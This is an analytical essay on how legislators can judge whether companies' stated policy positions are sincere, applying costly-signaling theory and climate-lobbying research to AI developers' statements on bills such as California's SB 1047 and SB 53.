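A company can tie its hands by announcing that it will submit to outside audits within a year and signing contracts to pay customers $30 million if it doesn't. The contracts cost a company that keeps its word nothing beyond the audits. Without the contracts, the penalty is whatever employees, customers and journalists would impose, which is harder for a legislator to estimate. The company risks having to keep the promise after circumstances have changed.

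Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will pay in the future whatever happens. A developer might commit $4 million a year for five years to an independent testing laboratory. If the developer can stop after the first year, a legislator should be wary of counting the full $20 million. Quek notes that such a signal may need tied hands to support it, for example a contract that makes stopping expensive.

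Quek's fourth mechanism is a reducible cost, which the sender incurs now but can offset later by following through. Suppose a developer promises to report safety incidents to the state and spends $20 million on a reporting system before any law requires one. The developer needs the system to keep its promise, so the money is wasted only if it breaks the promise.

Recoverable costs and tied hands have an advantage over a plain donation. In the earlier example, a donation of more than $25 million deterred the sincere company too. If a sincere company gets its money back by following through, the payment can be as large as needed to deter an insincere one. This works only if the insincere company can't recover its money too.

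CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has applied the four mechanisms to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers as installment costs. Real acts often combine several mechanisms. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) observes that mobilizing troops sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the odds of winning a war. This combination makes bluffing possible, unlike in models with only one mechanism.

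Quek tested how people judge the four kinds of signal in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
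| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of low cost, only the kind the sender could recover made a threat more credible than a free one. One possible reason is that a half-hearted signal draws attention to the cost the sender was unwilling to bear. If legislators react similarly, a company may gain nothing from a token donation. High installment costs also had little effect, and the difference from a free threat was not statistically significant.

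The rows are hard to compare. A threat that costs nothing should be equally credible in all four, but its average rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording probably influenced participants. The participants also weren't politicians, although there is some evidence that politicians react similarly. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected their judgments of resolve, as they did the public's.

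### How costly lobbying can do harm

A costly signal can inform a legislator and still leave other people worse off. Rasmusen (1993) shows how in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*. A legislator wants to vote as her voters wish, but doesn't know whether they favor a bill. A lobby knows whether they do, but wants the bill to pass either way. The lobby can spend money on lobbying her, and she can pay to find out for herself.

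If the lobby spoke up only when voters favored the bill, the politician would stop checking what voters wanted, and the lobby could bluff safely. If she always checked, the lobby would never bluff, and checking would be a waste of effort. In the equilibrium that Rasmusen studies, the lobby therefore sometimes bluffs and the politician sometimes checks.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that voters oppose the bill. The legislator loses 10 points for a wrong vote. The bill is worth $4 million to the lobby, and lobbying costs $1 million. The table applies Rasmusen's formulas to an issue that is easy to investigate and one that is hard, assuming that checking the lobby's claim takes as much effort as investigating from scratch.

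| | Investigating costs 2 points | Investigating costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| What she does if there is no lobbying | Investigates | Votes no without investigating |
| Chance of a wrong vote without lobbying | 0% | 30% |
| Chance of a wrong vote with lobbying | 1.9% | 5% |
| Lobby's average gain without lobbying | $1.2m | $0 |
| Lobby's average gain with lobbying | $0.9m | $0.9m |
| Legislator's average loss without lobbying | 2 points | 3 points |
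| Legislator's average loss with lobbying | 0.75 points | 2 points |

When investigating takes little effort, lobbying hurts both the voters and the lobby. The legislator would have discovered the truth without lobbying, but with it she saves effort by relying partly on a lobby that sometimes bluffs. The lobby has to pay $1 million for a result it would have got for free whenever voters were on its side. When investigating takes a lot of effort, lobbying helps everyone, because the legislator would otherwise have voted in ignorance.

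More expensive lobbying makes wrong votes more common in this model. If the cost of lobbying rises from $1 million to $2 million, the legislator checks 50% of the time instead of 75%, because the expense already discourages bluffing. The lobby bluffs as often as before, but fewer of its bluffs are caught, so the chance of a wrong vote doubles from 1.9% to 3.8% on the issue that is cheap to investigate. An AI developer's expensive campaign for a safety bill could have a similar effect if legislators relied on it instead of asking their own staff what the bill would do.

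### A checklist for judging an act

A legislator can rarely quantify the separating condition reliably, but she can ask four questions about any act a company offers as proof of its dissent.

- Who pays? The cost has to fall on the company whose sincerity is in doubt. A donation from an executive's own fortune is evidence of what the executive wants, and the company may want something else.
- Can the company recover the cost? She should subtract anything that an insincere company would also get back, such as extra sales from the publicity. Money that a company recovers only by keeping its promise doesn't weaken the signal.
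- Would an insincere company pay it too? This depends on how much the company gains if legislators believe it, and on how much the act would hurt a company that secretly opposes the bill. An act that could change the outcome is better evidence than an equally expensive one that couldn't.
- Can the audience see it? Legislators need to know about both the act and its cost before they vote. A secret donation can help a bill to pass, but it can't change their minds about the donor. If they discover it later, though, it may be more convincing than a donation the company announced, because a company that expected no credit had little reason to pay for a bill it didn't want.

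## How far companies' lobbying departs from their statements

A legislator who hears a company break with its trade association needs a starting estimate of how likely the company is to mean it. In the examples so far, that estimate was an assumed 50%. Research on how often companies say one thing and lobby for another can improve it slightly.

The gap between a company's statements and its lobbying is the difference between what it says it supports and what it, or an association it funds, asks lawmakers to do. This gap takes three forms.

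- A company contradicts itself. ExxonMobil, Glencore and Stellantis made green pledges while quietly lobbying against climate action, according to research that Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) cite in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*.
- Its association contradicts it. Volkswagen, Ford and Volvo lobbied for the European Union's plan to phase out combustion-engine cars by 2035, while powerful car industry associations lobbied against it. The example comes from Toenshoff (2026), in *Collective irresponsibility*.
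- It stays silent while its association acts. In 2020 Volkswagen said nothing in public about the EU's proposed Euro 7 emission standards, but lobbied against them through two associations.

Volkswagen appears twice because it spoke for itself when its position was popular and let its associations speak for it when its position was unpopular. Self-contradiction is fairly good evidence of insincerity. Silence, or a disagreement between a company and its association, is more ambiguous.

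Nearly all the research concerns climate policy, because researchers can score lobbying against the Paris Agreement and climate bills have been around long enough for thousands of companies to leave a record. Investors also want the information, and InfluenceMap, a London nonprofit, has worked with them since 2017 to check companies' climate disclosures.

### How InfluenceMap scores a company

Much of the evidence depends on InfluenceMap's scores. Its analysts collect what a company has told governments and the public, using websites, investor calls, replies to consultations, press reports and freedom of information requests. They sort this material into eleven topics, such as carbon taxes and renewable energy, and score each position from −2 (clearly against climate policy) to 2 (clearly for it). They then combine the scores into a total from 0 to 100, or a grade from A to F. In February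 2025, company totals ranged from 15 to 89.

Each company also gets a separate score for its associations. This is an average of the associations' own scores, weighted by how closely the company is tied to each one, so a seat on the board counts for more than ordinary membership.

A company's own score excludes any topic on which it has said nothing. Suppose a company strongly supports renewable energy (2) and never mentions carbon taxes, while its association mildly supports renewable energy (1) and strongly opposes carbon taxes (−2). With equal weights and a straight conversion to the 100-point scale, the company scores 100 and the association about 38. The two differ only slightly on renewable energy, the one topic both address, but their scores are 62 points apart, mostly because the company has said nothing about carbon taxes.

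### When companies speak and when they leave it to the association

Toenshoff used the scores of about 450 large companies to test whether reputation explains the gap. A company that sells to the public in a competitive market can lose customers over unpopular lobbying, while a parts supplier or a local electricity monopoly faces less of that risk. Toenshoff counted about 38% of the companies as exposed to consumers in this way.

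The gap between a company's score and its associations' was about 7 points wider for these companies than for the rest, and about 5 points wider within the same sector. The scores have a standard deviation of around 13, so the difference is sizeable. Toenshoff then separated open disagreement from silence, with these estimates:

| | Companies that sell to consumers | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
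| Company takes a greener position than its associations, when both take one | 72% | 63% |
| Company stays silent when its associations oppose climate policy (−1.5) | 33.5% | 26% |
| Company stays silent when its associations support climate policy (1.5) | 4% | 10.5% |

Companies that sell to consumers were about eight times as likely to stay silent when their associations opposed climate policy as when they supported it. For other companies, the ratio was about two and a half. Lack of interest can't explain this, because a company that didn't care about climate policy would be equally likely to stay silent in both cases.

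But a company that dislikes its association's position and wants to avoid a quarrel will also say nothing, and would presumably be glad to join in when the association says something popular. The data are also too coarse to match a company's position with its association's on the same bill. Both may have talked about carbon taxes, but in different countries. Toenshoff doesn't treat the results as proof of cause and effect.

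### Do customers notice?

The reputation theory holds only if customers punish a company more for its own lobbying than for its association's. To test this, Toenshoff surveyed 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Everyone read a short text about aviation emissions and climate policy. Some also read that one airline had lobbied against climate measures, that another had lobbied for them, that the airline association had lobbied against them, or some combination of these. Respondents then chose between flights on the two airlines. The greener airline's flight cost the same or up to €30 more.

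| Lobbying that respondents read about | Change in the share choosing the greener airline |
|---|---|
| Less green airline, against | +28 points |
| Greener airline, in favor | +28 points |
| Both airlines | +38 points |
| Association only, against | No significant change |
| Association against, greener airline in favor | +30 points |
| Association and both airlines | +36 points |

News of the association's lobbying lowered both airlines' ratings somewhat, but it gave people no reason to prefer one airline over the other. It also didn't move them to take the train or make them more willing to fly less. Companies can therefore safely do unpopular lobbying through an association. The less green airline lost about 7 points less when it lobbied alongside the association than when it lobbied alone.

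The results for the greener airline matter more for judging dissent. It gained about as much when the association was lobbying against its position as when the association wasn't mentioned. Respondents weren't told whether the airline was a member, and they evidently didn't hold the possibility against it. If real customers respond the same way, a company can get the full benefit of a popular position while its dues pay for lobbying against that position, which would appeal to an insincere company as much as to a sincere one.

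These purchases were hypothetical and made moments after reading about the lobbying, so real reactions are surely weaker. Companies still seem to worry about them. One association's representative told Toenshoff that members were "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react to their lobbying.

### What associations spend

Eighty-nine US trade associations active on climate issues spent $3.4 billion, or 13% of their revenue, on political activities between 2008 and 2018, according to estimates from their tax filings. The last column below compares associations in industries that have generally opposed climate policy (coal, steel, rail, oil and gas, transportation and utilities) with those in renewable energy.

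| Activity | Total spending | Opposing industries' spending per $1 from renewable energy |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and promotion | $2.16 billion | $41 |
| Lobbying | $729 million | $14 |
| Grants to other organizations | $394 million | $33 |
| Political contributions | $105 million | $13 |

Associations spent about three times as much on advertising as on lobbying. When companies such as Accenture disclose the share of their dues that goes to lobbying, that figure may therefore leave out much of what the dues pay for. Interviews with association executives also suggest that members want associations to shield them from public attention. A vice president of government affairs at one association said that companies "don't want to be the name on the door".

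The totals cover everything the associations spent on politics, including on issues unrelated to climate. Sorting the associations by industry is also debatable. The spending comparison counts utilities among the opponents, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessing Trade and Business Groups' Positions on Climate Change* (2013) rated the Edison Electric Institute, which represents private utilities, as favorably as the wind and solar associations. It found that the institute accepted the science, supported action and had endorsed a specific policy.

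An association's tax filings show how much money supports its position, which gives some idea of how little a dissenting member's press release is likely to offset. They don't show whether any particular member agreed with the spending.

### What companies spend themselves

Leippold and colleagues studied companies' own lobbying, using 288,596 federal reports from 4,036 US-listed companies between 2001 and 2025. About 10% of the reports concerned climate. If a report listed four issues and one was about climate, they counted a quarter of its cost as climate lobbying.

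US law doesn't require companies to disclose which side they lobbied for, so Leippold and colleagues inferred it from political donations. They classified a company's climate lobbying as anti-climate if its executives had given at least 75% of their donations to Republicans over the previous three years, and as pro-climate if they had given that share to Democrats. When executives' donations met neither threshold, the researchers used the lobbyists' own donations. By this measure, companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 for it.

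The inference is bold, since a Republican executive may run a company that wants subsidies for solar panels. When Leippold and colleagues tested it, the inferred positions agreed with InfluenceMap's scores and with companies' answers to an investor survey. Carbon-intensive companies spent more on anti-climate lobbying, and those with more green patents spent more on pro-climate lobbying. The estimated measurement error was about 3% for anti-climate lobbying but 24% for pro-climate lobbying, so the pro-climate figure is much less reliable.

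They also used a language model to classify the descriptions in the climate reports. It found no clear position in 76% of them and classed 20% as pro-climate and 4% as anti-climate, whereas classifying the reports by donations had split them almost evenly. Companies may describe popular lobbying plainly and unpopular lobbying vaguely, or the donation-based method may misclassify much pro-climate lobbying. Either way, a legislator who wants to compare a company's statements with its lobbying will usually learn little from its federal reports.

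Leippold and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their August 2024 version that companies had recently tried to "camouflage" their climate lobbying. HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a summary of that version, explains that companies avoided explicit climate terms in their reports. The practice was especially common among companies that had just begun lobbying on climate or had switched from the anti-climate to the pro-climate side. A wish to hide unpopular lobbying does not easily explain why companies that had switched to the pro-climate side would do this. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions camouflage.

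Leippold and colleagues divided associations' climate lobbying among their members by revenue. This added about 13% to companies' own anti-climate lobbying and 4% to their pro-climate lobbying. Associations therefore do more for the anti-climate side, as Toenshoff's theory predicts, but companies do most of the measured lobbying in their own names. The ways companies' own lobbying contradicts their statements may deserve more attention than they get. But the calculation leaves out advertising, and dividing the money by revenue is only a guess at who is responsible.

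Investors seem to learn from the spending. Among reports that mentioned climate, a one-standard-deviation increase in disclosed anti-climate lobbying went with a 0.36% fall in the company's share price over two days, relative to the market. Leippold and colleagues think the lobbying reveals how much a company expects to lose from climate rules. In that sense it works like a costly signal, though presumably an unintended one.

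### Pledges without support

Leippold and colleagues measured what companies lobbied for but didn't compare it with what each company had promised. InfluenceMap made that comparison for 293 companies from the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. According to Trellis' *More than half of companies risk 'net zero greenwash', report says*, 58% of the companies with a net-zero or similar target were at risk of "net zero greenwash" because their lobbying didn't match the target. InfluenceMap rated about a fifth of all the companies as misaligned with the Paris Agreement, 62% as mixed, and only 15 companies as aligned.

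The 58% combines all three forms of the gap, so it shouldn't be read as the share of companies that contradict themselves. Many companies landed in the mixed group partly because they belonged to the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Disney got a D, although InfluenceMap found that it had very little direct engagement with climate policy. It belonged to the US and California chambers of commerce, and one of its executives sat on the California chamber's board. Because the 58% is calculated by counting membership against companies, it can't also be evidence that membership should count against them.

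InfluenceMap counted the web pages on which companies used the term "net zero". Companies with more of these pages were barely more supportive of climate policy than those with fewer. Emerson Electric and Lowe's each had more than 2,000 such pages and a grade of D, while General Mills and PayPal had fewer than 20 and a grade of B. This weak relationship is close to what the theory of cheap talk predicts.

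InfluenceMap's *CEOs Outplayed on Climate Lobbying* (2021) compared the main business associations in the United States, Europe and Japan with groups that represent chief executives of similar companies. The executives' groups had come to support climate goals and some specific policies. The associations also supported the goals, but they lobbied against policies for reaching them, and did so more than twice as intensively as the executives' groups lobbied. Microsoft was a member of one of the associations, the US Chamber of Commerce, while its chief executive belonged to one of the executives' groups, the Business Roundtable.

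Ceres, a nonprofit that campaigns for corporate action on climate, studied 104 companies from the S&P 100 index in 2022. About 90% acknowledged climate change as a material risk and 65% had called for policies to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to Roll Call's *Companies often don't match climate talk and lobbying, study says*. But only half disclosed that they had lobbied for such policies in the previous three years, and nearly a third had lobbied against at least some of them. These figures imply that at least 15% of the companies called for climate policies without disclosing any lobbying for them, and that at least a fifth acknowledged the risk but lobbied against some such policies.

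Very few of these companies examined their associations in public. In Ceres' *Companies are improving as climate policy advocates* (2022), 8% had published an assessment of their associations' climate policies, 5% had acknowledged that the associations obstructed climate action, and 3% (about three companies) had disclosed any attempt to change their positions. Sustainable Brands' *Analysis of US Utilities Reveals Inconsistent Climate-Policy Advocacy* describes a follow-up in which electric utilities did better, with 33% having assessed their associations. Such counts need little judgment by the scorer, but they miss whatever companies don't publish, including private efforts to change an association's position.

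### Has the gap narrowed?

InfluenceMap studied 200 EU companies and found that the share whose own lobbying was in line with the 1.5°C goal rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2025, while the misaligned share fell from 34% to 14%. ESG Post's *Corporate climate lobbying in the EU becomes more science-aligned* reports that trade associations lagged behind, with only 12% rated positively.

Progress among the world's largest emitters has been less steady. InfluenceMap's *Climate Positive Investors Are Driving Progress on Corporate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that the number of misaligned companies in a group of 165 fell by 5% in 2024, mostly because their associations' lobbying improved. A year later, Climate Action 100+ (2025), the investor coalition that monitors these companies, reported that progress had stalled. Alignment through associations had fallen by 2%, and the share of companies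 meeting all of InfluenceMap's criteria for real-world lobbying had fallen from 4% to 2%. The quality of North American companies' disclosures had fallen by more than 20%.

Most companies still disclose little about their trade associations. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) covers 450 companies. Nearly three-quarters reported something about their own climate lobbying, but only 15% did so completely and accurately, and almost 90% said little or nothing useful about their associations. A separate S&P Global analysis found that 14% of companies reported on both their own climate lobbying and their associations' positions.

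### Does paying dues amount to endorsement?

Most of these studies treat membership of an obstructive association as a mark against a company. Companies have reasonable objections to this.

Companies join associations for many reasons besides lobbying, such as insurance, advice and contacts. But these reasons apply more to small companies than to large ones, which can buy their own advice and, in Toenshoff's account, are more likely to join for political reasons. Zinnbauer (2025), in *Not in my name*, compares a member company to a parent who joins a club for children's education, pays the fees and perhaps sits on the board, and then finds the club lobbying to cut school funding. WRI's *Who Is Speaking on Climate Policy for Your Company?* holds companies responsible for making sure that those who claim to speak for them share their views.

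This is a good argument that a company bears some of the blame for lobbying it knowingly pays for, but it is a weaker argument about what the company believes, which is what a legislator wants to know. In 2021, Ceres found that nearly three-quarters of the large companies it assessed belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce. Membership is so common that it reveals almost nothing about a company's views. For example, if 75% of companies that opposed climate policy were members, and 70% of those that supported it, learning that a company was a member should raise a legislator's estimate of the chance that it opposed climate policy from 50% to only 52%.

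The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that an association's position may also reflect the views of only some of its members. Meager (2024) reports in *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate* that influential fossil fuel companies, for which climate policy can be a matter of survival, pull associations toward the "lowest common denominator". Toenshoff treats an association's position as an average of its members' views, weighted by the effort each puts into influencing it. Suppose nine members mildly favor a bill (a score of 1) and put in one unit of effort each, while a tenth strongly opposes it (−2) and puts in 20 units. The weighted average is about −1.1, so the association opposes the bill even though nine of its ten members favor it.

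The nine could have tried harder, but Toenshoff notes that a company gets no public credit for arguing inside an association. A company with popular views may prefer to spend its effort on statements in its own name and leave the association to members who oppose those views. Its statements could then differ from the association's lobbying without hypocrisy, though this would also suggest that the company cared more about credit than about changing that lobbying.

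A member that disagrees with its association can at least say so, as the Union of Concerned Scientists recommended in 2013, but few do. According to S&P Global, Ceres found in 2021 that only eight companies had urged the US Chamber in the previous five years to change its climate position. The Dutch company DSM did press the Chamber, and in 3BL Media's *Despite Ambitious Corporate Pledges, Major U.S. Companies Shy From Climate Policy Lobbying*, its North American president promised to keep doing so. A few companies have gone further and left associations over climate. Since members can disagree openly and stay, "we don't agree with everything our associations do" is a poor excuse for never naming an example.

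Companies can also question the scorers' neutrality. Ceres openly campaigns for climate policy. InfluenceMap says it takes no position on government policy and measures companies against outside benchmarks such as the UN climate panel's reports. But its staff urge companies to lobby in line with climate science, and it works with investors who press them to do so. The studies are also less independent of one another than they look. Toenshoff uses InfluenceMap's scores, Climate Action 100+ relies on its assessments, and Ceres is one of the investor networks behind Climate Action 100+.

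The strongest reason to trust InfluenceMap's scores is that others can check them, since they are based largely on public documents. Leippold and colleagues' measure, which starts from political donations, also gives similar results. Outright bias in sorting companies is therefore unlikely, but people can still disagree about what should count as opposition. A company might sincerely want lower emissions and think a particular bill is a bad way to get them. One such case proves little, but this explanation is less believable when a company supports the goal and opposes every serious policy for reaching it.

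### What carries over to AI

Toenshoff's reputation theory probably applies to AI developers. Several of them sell directly to the public, and a dissatisfied user can switch chatbots more easily than cars. If safety rules are popular with users and employees, developers are likely to endorse them in their own names and leave any opposition to trade associations. A public endorsement from a developer that still pays dues to those associations would then be weak evidence of sincerity, as it is for an airline.

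These numbers don't carry over to AI developers, because a difference like the one between 72% and 63% shows up only across hundreds of companies, and there are only six developers here and a handful of bills. The earliest of those bills, SB 1047, reached the governor only in 2024, so most developers have little record to score. Inferring positions from political donations also requires an issue that divides the parties sharply. On the environmental voting scores that Leippold and colleagues used, Democrats in Congress averaged above 0.8 out of 1 and nearly all Republicans scored below 0.2. AI safety divides the parties much less sharply.

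An association's position is easier to trace when few of its members are AI developers. Most of TechNet's members, for example, will never have to comply with SB 53, so a legislator can list the members with a direct stake and ask each one where it stood. She still couldn't assume that one of them drove TechNet's opposition, because other members might worry about the precedent or the cost of the AI services they buy.

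Ceres's question is the easiest to apply to AI developers, because anyone can check, without judging the bills' merits, whether a developer has published a list of the AI bills on which it disagrees with its trade associations.

Leippold and colleagues used a language model to read companies' survey answers. They told it not to take the word "support" at face value, and to look for requests for delays, exemptions, weaker penalties or voluntary rules in place of binding ones. A legislator could check for self-contradiction in the same way when reading a developer's letter about a bill, or a private request to lawmakers if one comes to light.

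The rule is hard to apply to preemption. Leippold and colleagues counted requests to override stronger state or local rules as anti-climate. By that standard, a developer that backed the FRONTIER Act's original limits on state laws would count as asking for weaker regulation. But the developer might sincerely believe that one federal law would make AI safer than differing state laws would. Climate researchers can appeal to the Paris Agreement when companies dispute their scoring. AI policy has no comparable agreed goal, so anyone who scores AI lobbying must first decide what good regulation would look like.

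## Testimony, public letters and endorsements by AI developers

There are so few AI developers and bills that each case can be examined on its own. Most of the record consists of testimony, letters to legislators and governors, and endorsements. How much these statements reveal depends on what each company risked by making them.

### What a statement on the record can cost

Lying to Congress under oath is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A second law covers unsworn false statements, but in Congress it applies mainly to committee investigations and administrative paperwork, so it usually doesn't cover a letter endorsing a bill. Both laws punish only false statements of fact. "Congress should license AI developers" is a proposal, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the witness didn't want it adopted. The threat of prosecution makes a developer's claims about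 its own safety testing more believable, but adds little credibility to its claims about which laws it wants.

California's SB 53 also leaves developers free to exaggerate their enthusiasm for future bills. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

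Embarrassment is a more realistic penalty. A company that publicly reverses itself looks unreliable, so taking a clear position makes it a little harder to back out later. But this works only if other people can recognize a reversal, which is much easier when the company has endorsed a numbered bill with a published text.

A company can also damage its relations with investors and other developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such pressure in a December 2026 post on X, translated in full into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). Amodei said that an investor had made extreme, mafia-like threats to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright. He also said that parts of the government had been hostile to Anthropic partly because it was willing to fight for state laws. Amodei named nobody and was defending his company's record, so outsiders can't check how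 much harm Anthropic suffered.

The biggest cost of endorsing a bill may be that the bill passes. Suppose a company secretly opposes a bill but would gain goodwill worth $15 million by endorsing it. The table shows, with invented figures, when the endorsement would be profitable.

| What the company says | Cost of the law to the company | Increase in the bill's chance of passing | Company's expected net gain |
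|---|---|---|---|
| "We support regulation" | No particular law | None | +$15m |
| Endorses a bill that codifies what it already does | $5m | 10 points | +$14.5m |
| Endorses a demanding bill that is sure to fail | $300m | None | +$15m |
| Endorses a demanding bill in a close fight | $300m | 10 points | −$15m |

This company would avoid endorsing a bill only if the bill was demanding and the fight over it was close. A costly signal therefore has to name a bill, but naming one is not enough.

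### Altman's testimony and OpenAI's later positions

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license the development of AI models above some level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits.

In his May 2023 Senate testimony, Sam Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. This was far more specific than a call for thoughtful regulation, but he wasn't endorsing a bill, and Congress wasn't close to creating such an agency. Even if OpenAI had opposed licensing, it could have made the same proposal with little risk that Congress would adopt it.

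A month later *TIME* reported, based on documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 model as inherently high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Altman had testified in favor of licenses for models more powerful than GPT-3, so the lobbying doesn't flatly contradict his testimony. But it does suggest that OpenAI was more relaxed about strict rules for future models than for the ones it was selling.

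OpenAI's position in the United States then moved in the same direction. In March 2025, the company asked the White House to give developers relief from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

Altman may have honestly changed his mind, since AI had changed a lot in two years and by 2025 he was worried about losing to China. But journalists noticed the reversal, and there is no obvious sign that OpenAI lost customers or access to lawmakers because of it. If a chief executive can abandon sworn testimony with so little consequence, the fear of later embarrassment can't have done much to make the original testimony credible.

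### The letters on SB 1047

In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to the California legislature that it would support SB 1047 if the bill was amended. It objected in particular to a new state agency and to penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had happened. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions in August. The amendments dropped the agency, narrowed enforcement before harm, and replaced criminal penalties for perjury in developers' safety filings with civil ones.

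On August 21, 2024, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the "benefits likely outweigh its costs" for SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. The same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that Congress should handle the safety of frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta had also objected in letters. Elon Musk, who ran xAI, posted on August 26 that California "should probably pass" the bill. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

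OpenAI's letter opposing the bill is easy to believe, because many AI researchers favored the bill and a company that wanted it to pass had little reason to say otherwise. OpenAI's argument for a federal law is harder to assess, because a company gives up nothing by asking for a law that Congress shows no sign of passing.

Anthropic's letter is more ambiguous. It supported the bill only after Wiener had weakened it, partly at Anthropic's request, and the wording left room for retreat in either direction. In the December post, Amodei defends the company's approach as an attempt to get the strongest bill that could become law. Anthropic had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and all of them detested it. (Anthropic, with about 500 employees, didn't count itself as large.)

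Amodei says he spent many hours a day for several weeks on the bill. He asked other companies about their objections, drafted alternative structures, and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition, and he thinks it nearly succeeded. When that failed, Anthropic sent its cautious letter anyway, and Amodei called the governor to repeat the company's position.

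The weeks of work suggest that Anthropic was not indifferent, but a company that wanted a weak law would have been just as willing to spend weeks asking for amendments. The phone call is better evidence of support, because once the amendments were in, Anthropic could have stayed silent and let the governor hear only from opponents. The claim about the call is also riskier to invent than one about a private conversation with an ally, because Newsom's office could confirm or dispute what Amodei told him.

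Amodei has also emphasized different reasons on different occasions. In September 2025, he told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests might be too rigid and quickly become outdated. In December 2026, answering a critic from the AI safety community, he put more weight on political feasibility. Both reasons are compatible with the 2024 letters, but a legislator should still rely on the letters because Anthropic wrote them before it knew the outcome.

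Musk's post is decent evidence of his own view, since he had warned about AI risks for years and acknowledged that his position would upset some people, presumably including allies in the technology industry. It is weaker, indirect evidence of what xAI wanted, because it took moments to write and committed the company to nothing.

### Anthropic against the associations on SB 53

SB 53 was a much lighter bill, and this time Anthropic endorsed it without hedging. The endorsement came on September 8, 2025, three days after the last major amendments and three days before the committee hearing. KQED described Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill.

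The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet jointly signed the opposing letter. In its own letter, Anthropic disagrees with these associations on particular provisions, as the committee's analysis shows.

| Provision | Anthropic | The three associations |
|---|---|---|
| Full duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Appropriate, because it spares smaller companies | Wrong test, because small developers can build dangerous models |
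| Summaries of risks from models used internally | Listed among the bill's merits | Quarterly reports are unnecessary and could leak |
| Reports of critical incidents within 15 days | Supported | Too inflexible if an investigation takes longer |
| Whistleblower protections | Supported | Existing law is enough |
| Fines of up to $1 million | Supported as accountability | Excessive for paperwork errors, with no 60-day period to correct them |

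This is a much stronger statement than a general call for regulation. A legislator considering the 60-day correction period, for example, could point out that a company subject to the fines had accepted the bill without that period, which weakens the associations' claim to speak for the whole industry.

But the endorsement cost Anthropic little in another respect. The letter said that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and Amodei told KQED that Anthropic "actually already does" what the bill's transparency rules require. If so, compliance would add little to Anthropic's costs, and the company could have endorsed the bill for the publicity even if it cared nothing for safety laws.

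Anthropic did give up the freedom to stop publishing its safety policy. It warned in its letter that, without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programs and disclosures. Anthropic could face the same temptation. A company that publishes its safety policy voluntarily can stop in a bad year, but under SB 53 it would face penalties for stopping. The value of this freedom is hard to estimate, but it would be small for a company that fully expected to keep publishing and larger for one that had doubts.

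The same law would bind Anthropic's rivals, an arrangement the letter called a "level playing field". Anthropic's loss of freedom therefore can't be counted entirely as a sacrifice, though this doesn't settle whether the endorsement was a matter of commercial interest.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's endorsement could change the outcome. The Senate had already passed a version of the bill 37–0, and the committee had approved it 10–0. Newsom was less certain to sign it because he had vetoed SB 1047. KQED noted that Anthropic's support might help convince him, so the endorsement probably mattered more to him than to the legislature.

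Amodei's December post also bears on whether Anthropic secretly preferred the weaker version of the bill. In it, he says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be at least neutral. Amodei had told KQED before the bill passed that it could go further, so he did not invent this account entirely afterward. Publishing the stronger draft, with its date, would settle the question.

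### OpenAI's requests before and after SB 53

OpenAI doesn't appear on the committee's list of the bill's supporters or opponents, but it wrote to Newsom in August 2025. It proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

The September version of SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office accept compliance with designated federal laws or guidance instead, if they are at least as strict as the bill. This resembles the federal half of OpenAI's request but leaves out the EU code. A Politico report linked by KQED described Wiener's amendments as having "apparent input from OpenAI, others". Other companies and associations wanted similar changes, so OpenAI's influence on the amendments is uncertain.

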